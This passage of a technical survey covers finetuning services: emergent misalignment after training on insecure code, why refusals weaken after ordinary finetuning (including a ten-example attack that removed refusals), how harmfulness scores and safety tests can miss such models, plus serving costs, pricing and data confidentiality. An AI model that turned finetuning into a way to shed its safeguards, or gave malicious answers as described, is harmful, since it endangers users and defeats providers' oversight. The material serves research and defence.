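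How often the effect appears depends a lot on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Both figures come from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), which repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, with different random seeds. They then tested the models on 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do to someone who betrayed them. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with ending the friendship after training on secure code, but with hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. A judge rated three completions of each sentence from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein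 counted a model as affected only if the difference in ratings between its insecure and secure versions was statistically significant for both seeds.

Only two of the 12 open models met that standard. With the two seeds, the gap was 3.1 and 4.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 1.0 and 1.2 for Qwen3-235B. Three other models showed a significant gap with only one seed. GPT-4o was affected again, with 13 percentage points more misalignment on this test. Its weights aren't public, so it was finetuned in hosted jobs, and the finetuned model evidently passed OpenAI's harm tests. A test made of dangerous requests could easily miss a model that misbehaves when asked an ordinary question, such as one about a friend.

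The two affected open models both have more than 200 billion weights, but smaller models may also be vulnerable, because insecure code could be a weak trigger. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code and about 42% after training on harmful medical answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) lists the other standard datasets, which include risky financial advice and recommendations about extreme sports.

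Domingues and colleagues tried to make such results comparable. They finetuned eight open models on 13 datasets, and for 12 of these they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. Their 3,202 test items cover eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out any item on the subject of the training data, because a model that learned to give bad medical advice and then gives more of it has only learned its task. The controls showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways, so a provider can learn little from a single percentage about what to guard against. However, they trained each combination of model and dataset only once. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models changed category between seeds, so some of these differences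 may be due to chance.

One proposed explanation is that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. On this account, finetuning on thousands of bad answers strengthens a malicious character because that is an easy way to make them all more likely, and the character also appears when the subject changes. Some evidence fits this explanation. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes work that found similar internal patterns in separately finetuned models, and changing those patterns changed the models' behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used a model's internal activity before any narrow finetuning to partly predict how badly it would answer each question afterwards, which suggests that the tendency was already there. Other researchers attribute the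 effect to the intent that the data implies or to the training process. Domingues and colleagues note that each explanation rests on different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them against each other.

The risk is probably small for most customers. In the best-known experiments, every answer in the training file is bad, and few businesses would train on such a file by accident. The affected open models had also reached, on average, 93% of their final skill at the task before they showed any misalignment, so a shorter training job might avoid it.

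### Why refusals weaken

The more common problem, a loss of refusals after ordinary training, has three main explanations, and each has some experimental support.

One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists this among the leading accounts. A model writes one token at a time, so the chance of a harmful answer is roughly

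$$P(\text{harmful}) \approx P(\text{compliant opening}) \times P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid \text{compliant opening})$$

Suppose that after safety training, a model begins to comply with 1% of harmful requests, and goes on to give a harmful answer in 90% of those cases. It then answers harmfully 0.9% of the time. Nearly every example in a customer's file starts by answering the question, so finetuning makes compliant openings more likely in general. If the model begins to comply with 60% of harmful requests, the harmful rate rises to 54%, even though the model has learned nothing about harm.

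Guo and colleagues tested this by making a damaged model start every answer with a fixed apology such as "I'm sorry", without changing its weights. The harmful score fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for a Llama model with extensive extra safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for a version with less of it, so the opening strongly affects harmfulness but does not fully determine it. They also copied the internal state of a safe model's last layer into the damaged model just before its first word, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the last layer's state almost fully determines the next word.

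Another explanation concerns the direction of the updates. A gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Write $g_{\text{task}}$ for the gradient of the customer's loss, $g_{\text{safe}}$ for the gradient of a loss that measures failure to refuse, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. After one small step on the customer's data, the safety loss is

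$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{task}}) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{task}}$$

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the safety loss goes up. Zhang, Ma and colleagues measured these gradients in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and found that the safety gradients lay in a few directions and often conflicted with the gradients for mathematics and code. This would explain why more epochs do more damage, since each step moves the weights a little further along the same few directions.

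But conflict may not fully explain the harm. Guo and colleagues ranked harmless Alpaca examples by how strongly they conflict with safety and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 that conflict least. The harmful score still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. It reached 66.7% when they used another ranking method, and one of their models with extra safety training became more harmful after training on the low-conflict set than on the random one. The experiment doesn't rule out conflict as the full explanation, because low-conflict examples can still conflict somewhat with safety and the formula above holds only for small steps. It does suggest that removing the examples that conflict most won't be enough to prevent harm.

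Alssum and colleagues favour a third explanation, catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task gets worse at an old one, in this case refusing harmful requests. Consistent with this, Fraser and colleagues found that a Llama model's harmful score rose far less when they finetuned it on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions than when they used the datasets' original answers. This suggests that new content causes the harm, rather than the training process itself. But a model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them barely changes the weights, and the same result would also follow from the other two explanations.

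The evidence suggests that short finetuning jobs don't erase the knowledge a model needs to refuse harmful requests. Guo and colleagues repaired models finetuned on 100 ordinary examples with just ten safety examples, which brought the harmful score back to 0%. Ten examples are too few to teach a model what is dangerous, so the models must have kept that knowledge. Longer jobs may be different. When they trained all the weights on 5,000 examples, MMLU scores fell, which shows that those models were losing much more than refusals.

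### What moves the score

A harmfulness score depends on the test's prompts as well as the model. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary finetuning weakened refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals, so a test with many such prompts gives a higher score. Fraser and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that covers insults, the promotion of political beliefs and unqualified medical advice as well as terrorism. A 50% score on that set means something very different from 50% on weapons questions. Prompts can also miss harm that appears only in some contexts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three remedies reduced misalignment, but some of it still appeared in particular contexts, including entirely harmless ones.

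The choice of judge matters just as much. Using GPT-4o mini as the judge, Guo and colleagues measured harmfulness scores of 6.2% for the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B and 7.3% for Qwen2.5 7B. Zhang, Ma and colleagues used a purpose-built classifier on prompts from the same set and got 1.5% and 12.1%. Qwen's score is close to Llama's in the first study but eight times as high in the second. Other settings may have differed too, but either way, scores from separate papers shouldn't be ranked together.

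A judge's errors distort low scores most. If a judge wrongly flags a share $a$ of harmless answers and misses a share $b$ of harmful ones, a model whose true harmful score is $H$ gets a measured score of

$$H_{\text{measured}} = a + (1 - a - b)\,H$$

Huang and colleagues tested a moderation model that wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless data and missed 7.71% of harmful data. At those error rates, a perfectly safe model would get a harmfulness score of 3.6%, and a model with a true score of 50% would get 48.0%. The 2-point error at 50% hardly matters, but a provider that blocks any model scoring above 3% could reject a safe one.

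Judges that give grades also need a cut-off. Suppose ten answers get 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The harmful score is 20% if only a 5 counts as harmful, as in Qi and colleagues' test, but 40% if a 3 or higher counts. Changing the cut-off affects comparisons between scores less than it affects the scores themselves. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five cut-offs to 509,453 answers from an experiment on a different kind of training. At each cut-off, misalignment moved in the same direction in more than 96% of the runs.

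Chance also affects how harmful a model appears in tests. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word. Fraser and colleagues compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and found that their Llama models were more harmful on average at the higher setting, while Mistral models showed no clear difference. In one case, the same finetuned model responded to a request for racist abuse with a reprimand on one try and with the abuse on another. Five Llama models that differed only in their random seed had harmfulness scores between 73% and 82% after four epochs of finetuning on Dolly. A nine-point drop in the score after adding a defence could therefore be due to chance.

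Testing each prompt once also understates the risk from a user who keeps trying. If a model answers a dangerous request 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

The system prompt, the instructions a customer puts before every conversation, changes the score even without finetuning. Qi and colleagues used a different system prompt with each dataset, and the unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5% depending on the prompt. They used the same prompt before and after each finetuning job, so the increases they report come from finetuning. A provider that tests a finetuned model with its own standard prompt may get a score that doesn't reflect how the model behaves for the customer's end users.

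### Compliance and usable help

A model that stops refusing doesn't always become useful to someone who wants to do harm. Fraser and colleagues show this with a request for insults to use on a mother-in-law over Easter dinner. Their finetuned Llama model replied with a bland sentence about the economy and their finetuned Mistral model listed real insults, but the benchmark's judge counted both as compliance. When they scored the answers to hate-speech prompts for toxicity, Mistral's became clearly more toxic after finetuning, while Llama's changed much less, even though Llama complied more and more often.

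The gap is probably wider for technical requests, because instructions for attacking a computer network have to be correct to be dangerous, while insults need no expertise. A model whose MMLU score has fallen to 28% may agree to explain anything and get most of it wrong. Qi and colleagues suspect something similar in their results, where extra epochs on Alpaca did not always raise the harmful score, possibly because overfitting had made the models worse at answering any request.

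Some benchmarks are meant to measure both willingness and ability, and Fraser and colleagues recommend this for every category of harm. Measuring both matters most when a provider compares base models. A model with 8 billion weights and a frontier model could both have a harmful score of 30% after finetuning, but the frontier model's answers would be far more likely to work. The harmful score also counts every prompt equally, so a model that writes rude jokes but refuses questions about weapons can score worse than one that answers questions about weapons but refuses to write rude jokes. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect 0%, so the harmful score needs to be reported with customer accuracy.

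## What finetuning and its safety checks cost at scale

Measuring the accuracy and harmful score of one finetuned model takes little compute, but a provider with thousands of customers has to do it thousands of times, on processors that could otherwise train or serve models. Whether the provider can afford a particular check depends on how much it already spends on each job and request.

Throughput is the amount of work a service finishes per hour, counted in jobs or in tokens. For a given token throughput, the number of jobs finished depends on their size. A processor that trains on 4,000 tokens a second gets through 14.4 million an hour, which is enough for 24 jobs of 600,000 tokens or about a seventh of one job of 100 million. Queue time is how long a job waits before it starts. Latency is how long an end user waits for an answer, and engineers usually split it into the time to the first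 token and the time for each later token. Cost per job is what the provider spends from upload to deployable model.

A check that lowers throughput slightly can lengthen the queue a lot. If jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, queueing theory gives the average wait on one machine as

$$W = S\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where $S$ is the average time a job takes and $\rho$ is the share of the time that the machine is busy. With ten-minute jobs and a machine that is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 40 minutes. Suppose a safety check adds two minutes to every job. The machine is now busy 96% of the time, and the average wait is almost five hours. The provider can avoid this by buying more machines, but then the check costs more than the two minutes suggest.

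Training is a one-time cost, but serving a model costs money for as long as it is available. AWS's airline classifier cost $2.18 to train. Truong-Jones (2025), in *Hosting Costs?*, reported paying Microsoft $1.70 an hour to host a finetuned GPT-4o. At that rate, hosting would cost more than the classifier's training in under 80 minutes. The models and providers differ, but small training jobs are often followed by months of hosting, so a defence that makes serving more expensive can cost far more than one that makes training more expensive.

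### How small an adapter is

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. Each matrix $W$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns and turns a list of $d_{in}$ numbers into a list of $d_{out}$ numbers. LoRA leaves $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, which the customer or provider chooses. (Implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant.) Training changes only $A$ and $B$, so the number of trained weights per matrix, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) states it, is

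$$r\,(d_{in} + d_{out})$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has $16 \times 8{,}192 = 131{,}072$ weights, or 0.78% as many.

If 1,000 customers each finetune a model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, the provider needs 16 TB to keep a full 16 GB copy for each customer. If each customer instead has an adapter with 40 million weights, which takes 80 MB, the provider needs 80 GB for the adapters and 16 GB for the one base model they share. That adapter size is realistic, since Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) counts 0.70 billion adapter weights for Llama 3.1 8B at rank 256, which scales to about 44 million at rank 16.

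The saving is smaller for mixture-of-experts models. These contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. An adapter usually needs separate matrices for every expert. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rank-64 adapter takes 0.21 GB on Llama 3 8B but 6.18 GB on Qwen3 30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer. The Qwen model itself takes 60 GB, so its adapter is only about ten times smaller than a full copy, compared with 200 times smaller in the 8-billion-weight example.

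Adapters also reduce the memory needed for training. Besides the weights, standard training stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight it trains, often at four bytes each. This adds 96 GB when training all 8 billion weights, but about half a gigabyte when training 40 million adapter weights. According to Thinking Machines Lab, full finetuning usually needs ten times as many processors as running the same model, while adapter training needs only slightly more than running it. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), cut the number of trained weights for GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 but the memory only by a factor of three, because the processors still had to hold all 175 billion weights of the base model.

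The saving in computation is smaller still. For one $N \times N$ matrix $W$, the forward pass takes $N^2$ multiplications per token. Full training takes $3N^2$, with $N^2$ each for the forward pass, the backward pass that carries the error to earlier layers, and the gradient for $W$. Adapter training skips the gradient for $W$ but adds a little computation for $A$ and $B$, for a total of $2N^2 + 6Nr$. With $N = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, that is 67% of full training. An adapter job therefore still sends every training token forwards and backwards through the whole base model, and any defence that adds passes adds nearly the full computation of those passes.

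### When adapters match full finetuning

These savings would matter little if adapters made customers' models less accurate. Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters with full finetuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. It tested adapter ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. In supervised finetuning on small and medium-sized datasets, high-rank adapters learned as fast as full finetuning and reached about the same loss. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank.

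A rough calculation shows where that point might lie. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and typical training text carries about 1 bit of new information per token. An adapter with 40 million weights could then memorise about 80 million tokens. A job of 600,000 tokens would use less than 1% of that capacity, and a single pass through 100 million tokens would slightly exceed it. The real limit is probably higher, because a customer wants the model to learn patterns rather than memorise the file.

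Reinforcement finetuning needs even less capacity. Each answer gets one score, which gives the model roughly 1 bit of information, however long the answer is. In one experiment, the model gave 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so it could learn at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights and did as well as full finetuning.

Adapters matched full finetuning only when they covered the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, and used a learning rate about ten times as high. In some settings, large batches hurt them more than they hurt full finetuning. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters of about the same size on the feed-forward layers. A provider that adapts only the attention layers to save money may therefore lower the accuracy of its customers' models.

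The supervised comparisons measured loss, which can change without a matching change in accuracy on customers' tasks. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells adapter training through Tinker. However, the experiments cover a wide range of settings, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for repeating them. For the few hundred or few thousand examples that most customers upload, there is little reason to expect full finetuning to be more accurate than adapter training.

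### Serving many adapters from one base model

To produce one token, a GPU (the kind of processor that runs most language models) has to read all the model's weights from its memory. This reading takes most of the time, so the GPU can calculate the next token for many requests while it reads the weights once. On a model with 7 billion weights, *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) measured 11 milliseconds for one short request and 13 milliseconds for 32 together. Processing the 32 requests one at a time, without batching, would take about 350 milliseconds.

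Ordinary batching only works if every request uses the same model. Punica made it work for requests that use different adapters on the same base model. For request $i$, which uses adapter $k$, each matrix produces

$$y_i = W x_i + B_k\,(A_k x_i)$$

The first term uses the same $W$ for everyone, and only the much smaller second term differs between customers. A request goes through these steps:

1. The customer's software sends a prompt and the name of its finetuned model, and the server looks up the adapter.
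2. If the adapter is not in the GPU's memory, the server copies it there. This took about 2 milliseconds in Punica, and the GPU continued with other requests in the meantime.
3. The request joins the current batch, and the GPU multiplies the inputs of all requests in the batch by $W$ in one operation.
4. The GPU multiplies each input by its own $A_k$ and then by its own $B_k$, handling requests for the same adapter together, and adds the results to those from $W$.
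5. After the last layer, every request in the batch has its next token. Finished requests leave, waiting ones take their places, and the cycle starts again.

On one A100, a data-centre GPU, Punica generated 1,044 tokens a second from the 7-billion-weight model, and the rate barely changed when every request used a different adapter. Chen, Ye and colleagues report 12 times the throughput of earlier systems, with 2 milliseconds of added delay per token. The earlier systems could only batch requests that used the same adapter, so with many adapters they often handled one request at a time.

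In *S-LoRA*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) served 2,000 adapters from a single GPU by keeping them all in the computer's main memory and copying only those in use to the GPU. The system completed 7.61 requests a second with 2,000 adapters, compared with 8.05 with five. When they instead merged each adapter into its own full copy of the model, throughput was 2.04 requests a second with five copies, and the GPU ran out of memory with 100.

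*Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) examines a week of traffic in October 2025 at an unnamed company with more than 1,000 adapters. The five busiest adapters received over 70% of the requests, and nearly all the others received far less than 1% each. Giving each of these less-used adapters its own GPU would leave most GPUs idle, so the company put many adapters on each server.

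Adapters on the same server can slow each other down. The GPU programs that Jaiswal and colleagues examined size their work to the highest rank in the batch. When a rank-8 adapter shared a GPU with a rank-128 adapter, the slowest 5% of its requests waited at least 84% longer for their first token than when all the requests were rank-8. Their system, LoRAServe, groups adapters of similar rank and moves them between servers as demand changes. In tests on real traffic, it achieved up to twice the throughput of earlier systems, or needed up to 50% fewer GPUs.

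Mixture-of-experts models have large adapters, and when a GPU has no room for another one, new requests must wait until others finish. Chen, Ruan and colleagues tested 256 adapters on Mixtral 8x7B, and when only a small share fitted in GPU memory, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds. They then put the adapters on separate GPUs that several copies of the base model could share. Across five models, this system handled an average of 3.05 times as many requests as S-LoRA within strict latency limits. In a smaller test, moving the adapters alone raised the wait from 0.78 to 0.99 seconds because the GPUs had to send data back and forth. The move was worthwhile only with faster loading and communication. The traffic was simulated, so a real service might gain more or less.

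### Training many adapters together

Training jobs can share a base model too. If every job loads its own copy, small jobs waste much of the memory and computing power they occupy. *tLoRA* (2026) combines jobs with different ranks and batch sizes into one program around a shared base model. This can raise total throughput but slow individual jobs, especially those that already had plenty of hardware, so tLoRA groups jobs based partly on their deadlines.

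Reinforcement finetuning leaves processors idle more often because the model has to generate answers and wait for their scores. The waiting gets worse when the model uses outside tools, such as a search engine, whose response times vary. *MARLaaS* (2026) measured low hardware use when it trained one customer's model at a time. The MARLaaS system generates answers for several customers' adapters in one batch and keeps weight updates short, so one customer's job can use the processors while another waits.

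A customer may also submit several jobs to get one good model. *PLoRA* (2025) finetuned four base models on four tasks and found that the best settings from a search gave better models than a popular tool's defaults. Each combination of settings needed its own training run. If a provider runs a full safety test on every resulting model, it must pay for 20 tests when a customer tries 20 combinations. Testing only the model the customer wants to deploy would avoid most of that cost.

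### What providers charge

Supervised and preference finetuning usually cost a fixed amount per training token. OpenAI's rates ranged from $3 to $25 per million tokens in June 2026, according to *OpenAI Fine-tuning Pricing 2026* (2026) by CostBench, an independent price tracker. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists finetuning as closed to new users, so these prices now apply only to existing customers.

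Reinforcement finetuning costs more, and its cost is harder to predict. OpenAI charges $100 an hour to train o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025. The finetuned model then costs $4 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens to use. OpenAI's July 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, also lists half-price input and output for customers who share their data, so keeping confidential records private can double the cost of using the model.

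The grader also affects the price of reinforcement finetuning. Microsoft (2026) recommends simple programs that compare text or run code, which are cheaper and more consistent than a language model. When only a language model can judge the answers, it suggests starting with the small GPT-4.1-nano and reserving GPT-4.1 for production or complicated scoring rules.

When a safety check makes a finetuning job longer, the customer pays for the extra time under hourly billing, and the provider pays under token billing. Microsoft switched from hourly to token billing in 2024, changing the price of finetuning GPT-3.5 Turbo from $45 an hour to $8 per million tokens (AliciaFrame, 2024, *Pricing Update*). A half-hour job with 600,000 tokens would have cost $22.50 before the change and $4.80 after it. OpenAI charges for reinforcement finetuning only for time in the core training loop (*Billing guide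 for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*), so customers presumably do not pay for the time OpenAI spends screening their data.

OpenAI lists a price per token for its finetuned models, so a customer with little traffic pays little. Microsoft instead charges by the hour for a standard deployment, which comes to about $1,265 in a 31-day month at the $1.70 an hour that Truong-Jones reported. For short tests, *What's new in Azure AI Foundry Fine Tuning* (davevoutila, 2025) announced a developer tier that hosts a finetuned model free for 24 hours, but without guarantees about reliability or where the data stays.

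Newer services advertise savings that no independent test has confirmed. Based on its own benchmarks, Snowflake claims that Cortex Training costs up to 61% less than competing services. Crusoe, a cloud company, says that customers stop paying as soon as their model stops improving, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development*. Crusoe charges by the GPU-hour for dedicated hosting. An adapter on a dedicated GPU gains nothing from shared batches, so a customer needs enough traffic to keep that GPU busy.

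### Costs per base model, per job and per request

A provider may pay for a defence once per base model, once per job, or every time an end user sends a request. Extra safety training before any customer uses the model is a cost per base model. Screening a training file and testing the finished model are costs per job, as are most changes to the training method. A monitor that reads prompts or answers is a cost per request. If $J$ jobs share a base model and each finetuned model receives $R$ requests, the average cost of safety per job is

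$$C = \frac{C_{\text{base}}}{J} + C_{\text{job}} + R\,c_{\text{request}}$$

Suppose a provider spends $50,000 once on extra safety training. Over 1,000 jobs, that is $50 per job, probably more than many of the jobs themselves cost. Over a million jobs, it is 5 cents per job. A large provider can therefore afford preparation that a small one cannot. Work that is repeated for each job costs the same per job at any volume, unless the provider finds a way to share it between jobs.

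The total cost of monitoring requests depends on traffic. If a monitor reads 300 tokens per request at $0.40 per million tokens, the input price listed in OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 mini*, it would cost $120 a month for a million requests and 12 cents for a thousand. In a service like the one Jaiswal and colleagues studied, monitoring would cost the most for the few busy adapters. For the hundreds of quiet ones, most of the safety cost would come from the checks on each finetuning job.

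### The same test on a small and a large job

If a customer trains for three epochs on 1,000 examples of 200 tokens each, the job processes 600,000 tokens. If the provider then tests the finished model on 2,000 prompts, with answers averaging 250 tokens, the test generates 500,000 tokens. After a job of 100 million training tokens, the same test would still generate 500,000 tokens, equal to only 0.5% of the training tokens.

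Training on the small file costs $1.80 at $3 per million tokens, the bottom of OpenAI's price range. The test costs $0.80 at GPT-4.1 mini's output price of $1.60 per million tokens. According to the formulas above, adapter training takes twice as much computation per token as generation. The time estimates assume that one GPU trains on 4,000 tokens a second and generates 1,044 a second, as Punica did.

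| | Small job | Large job |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 600,000 | 100 million |
| Price of training | $1.80 | $300 |
| Price of the test | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Training time | 2.5 minutes | 6.9 hours |
| Test time | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Test as a share of training, by price | 44% | 0.3% |
| Test as a share of training, by computation | 42% | 0.25% |
| Test as a share of training, by time | 320% | 1.9% |

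The time figures are worse than the others because a GPU can process all the tokens of a training example at once, but has to generate an answer one token at a time. For the small job, the test takes three times as long as the training. One GPU could run 24 such jobs an hour without the test, and fewer than six with it. Current systems generate text faster than Punica did in 2023, so the real gap may be smaller. The prices include the provider's profit but not the judge, which would add about 20 cents for reading the answers at GPT-4.1 mini's input price.

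An extra $0.80 adds less than 0.3% to a $300 bill but about 44% to a $1.80 bill, which is more typical of customers who upload a few hundred or a thousand examples. A defence that adds almost nothing to the cost of training on a large dataset in a paper may therefore be expensive for a hosted service.

### Which defences scale

The provider could save money by testing each job on 100 of the 2,000 prompts and running the rest only if something looks wrong, but a shorter test is more likely to miss a harmful model. If one job in ten needs the full test, testing generates about 75,000 tokens and costs 12 cents per job on average. A model that gives harmful answers to 2% of the prompts has a 13% chance of giving none in a 100-prompt test. If it gives harmful answers to only 0.5%, the chance is 61%.

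The provider therefore needs other signs of risk to decide which jobs get the full test, such as what the training file contains, who the customer is and what the model will be able to do. Job size is a poor guide. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples and less than $0.20 of training. A provider that tested only large jobs, where the test is cheap relative to the job's price, would have missed this attack.

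Sharing work between jobs makes the test cheaper without weakening it. A provider can write the test prompts, train the judge and record the base model's answers once, then use them for every job. It can also keep one base model loaded and swap adapters, which takes milliseconds. When traffic is low, test prompts can fill empty places in the batches that serve end users, so the test doesn't need a dedicated GPU, though it still uses computing power.

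Defences that give each customer a different version of the base model cost much more to run. Four copies of an 8-billion-weight model take up 64 GB, most of the memory of an 80 GB GPU, so 1,000 customers would need 250 GPUs just to keep their models ready, most of them almost idle. If the defence changes only the adapters, all the customers can share one base model and the service needs only enough GPUs for the traffic. A method that alters $W$ separately in each job can therefore be cheap during training but very expensive when the models are served. Overhead measurements for particular training methods usually cover only the training.

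If a provider changes the base model once for everyone, customers can still share it, so the provider can afford a great deal of extra safety training before it opens the model to them. Changing the model later is harder because an adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights and may be less accurate or less safe on another. If the provider updates the base model after 1,000 customers have finetuned it, it has to retrain and retest their adapters or keep the old version running alongside the new one. Rerunning 1,000 small finetuning jobs costs only about $1,800 at the prices above, but the provider may no longer have the training data, and every customer would have to check its model's accuracy again.

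Even a defence that changes only the adapter can affect other customers. If the defence needs a much higher rank than the customer's task, it uses more GPU memory and can slow down every request in the same batch. The 84% delay that Jaiswal and colleagues measured came from a single high-rank adapter served alongside others.

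## Keeping customers' data and models confidential

A customer's training file may contain patient letters, contracts or years of support chats. Keeping it confidential means that other customers cannot access the data or the model trained on it, the provider uses the data only as agreed, and the model does not reveal training records to its end users. Access controls and contracts can protect against other customers and the provider's staff, but they can't stop the model from revealing a patient's phone number to an authorized end user.

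The adapter needs as much protection as the training file, because it may have memorised some of that file's text. If the server applies the wrong adapter on a shared GPU, one customer's request runs on another customer's model.

### What three providers promise

Microsoft, AWS and Fireworks (a company that finetunes and serves open-weight models) all promise not to train their own general models on a customer's finetuning data, though Microsoft may do so if the customer gives permission. Their other commitments are mainly in Microsoft's data and privacy terms, AWS's *Encryption of custom models* and Fireworks' *Secure Training*.

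| | Microsoft | AWS | Fireworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Only the customer can use its model; OpenAI cannot see the data | Companies whose models AWS hosts cannot see prompts, answers or logs | Logically separate environments for dedicated workloads |
| Where training data sits | Microsoft's storage, in the customer's chosen geography | The customer's own storage | Fireworks' storage or the customer's own |
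| How long the provider keeps it | Until the customer deletes it | Until the job ends | Until the customer deletes it; 30 days for checkpoints and logs |
| Human review of requests | Flagged requests, unless the customer has an exemption | Only for certain models | By default, no stored prompts or answers to review |

Some of these promises cover less than they appear to. Microsoft stores data in the geography the customer chooses, but may process prompts elsewhere if the customer uses a global deployment. Fireworks advertises that sensitive training data "never persists on our platform", yet its standard service keeps the uploaded file until the customer deletes it. The claim applies to customers who leave the file in their own storage or use the low-level training API, which receives data in batches and stores no dataset. Those batches contain tokens, which anyone with the model's tokenizer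 can turn back into text.

OpenAI keeps finetuning files and job records until the customer deletes them, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and offers no zero-retention option for either. These claims all come from the companies themselves. Fireworks also lists security certifications that involve outside audits, but customers have no practical way to test the isolation.

Providers differ most in human review. Microsoft uses automatic systems, including language models, to check prompts and answers for signs of abuse. Authorised employees can then open flagged requests one at a time. For deployments in the European Economic Area, those employees work there. Microsoft can exempt approved customers from human review and the associated storage of prompts and answers, though automatic review may continue.

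An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* promised that no human would see any customer's prompts or answers. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* still promises this for customised versions of AWS's own models. But the newer *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and that AWS staff may read what a classifier flags. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic requires this as a condition of access. The rule does not affect Claude 3 Haiku, the only Anthropic model on AWS's finetuning list, but a provider that opened a frontier model to finetuning might well face the same condition.

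Microsoft promises unusually strict confidentiality in its safety checks on finetuned models. According to *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, it runs the checks in a private workspace for each customer and stores only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable".

### How a model comes to repeat a record

A model can often predict an ordinary sentence from patterns in other training examples. But nothing else in the file predicts a patient's phone number, so the model can lower its loss on the number only by memorizing the digits. Each extra copy of the record and each extra epoch push the same weights in the same direction. Even a single unusual record can have a strong effect, because the model predicts it badly and its gradient is large.

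Leakage can rise suddenly as the training data includes more copies of a record. If a phone number takes ten tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability $p$, it produces the whole number with probability $p^{10}$, which is 0.1% for $p = 0.5$, 11% for $p = 0.8$ and 60% for $p = 0.95$. A model may therefore have learned a good deal about a record long before anyone could extract it.

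To measure extraction, researchers give the model the text that comes just before a secret and check whether it continues with the secret. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) defines the memorised share of a dataset as

$$\text{Mem} = \frac{\text{number of endings the model reproduces exactly}}{\text{number of training examples}} \times 100\%$$

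when the model always picks its most likely next token. The usual test takes 100 tokens of training text, supplies the first 50 and asks for the other 50, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

A high score on this test doesn't prove that the model memorised anything, because some endings are easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore calls for the same test on similar text that was not in the training data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) shows why. After a small Llama model was finetuned on synthetic financial documents, it completed 3,601 names correctly, but it had already completed 3,402 before it had seen the documents.

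### What experiments on finetuned models find

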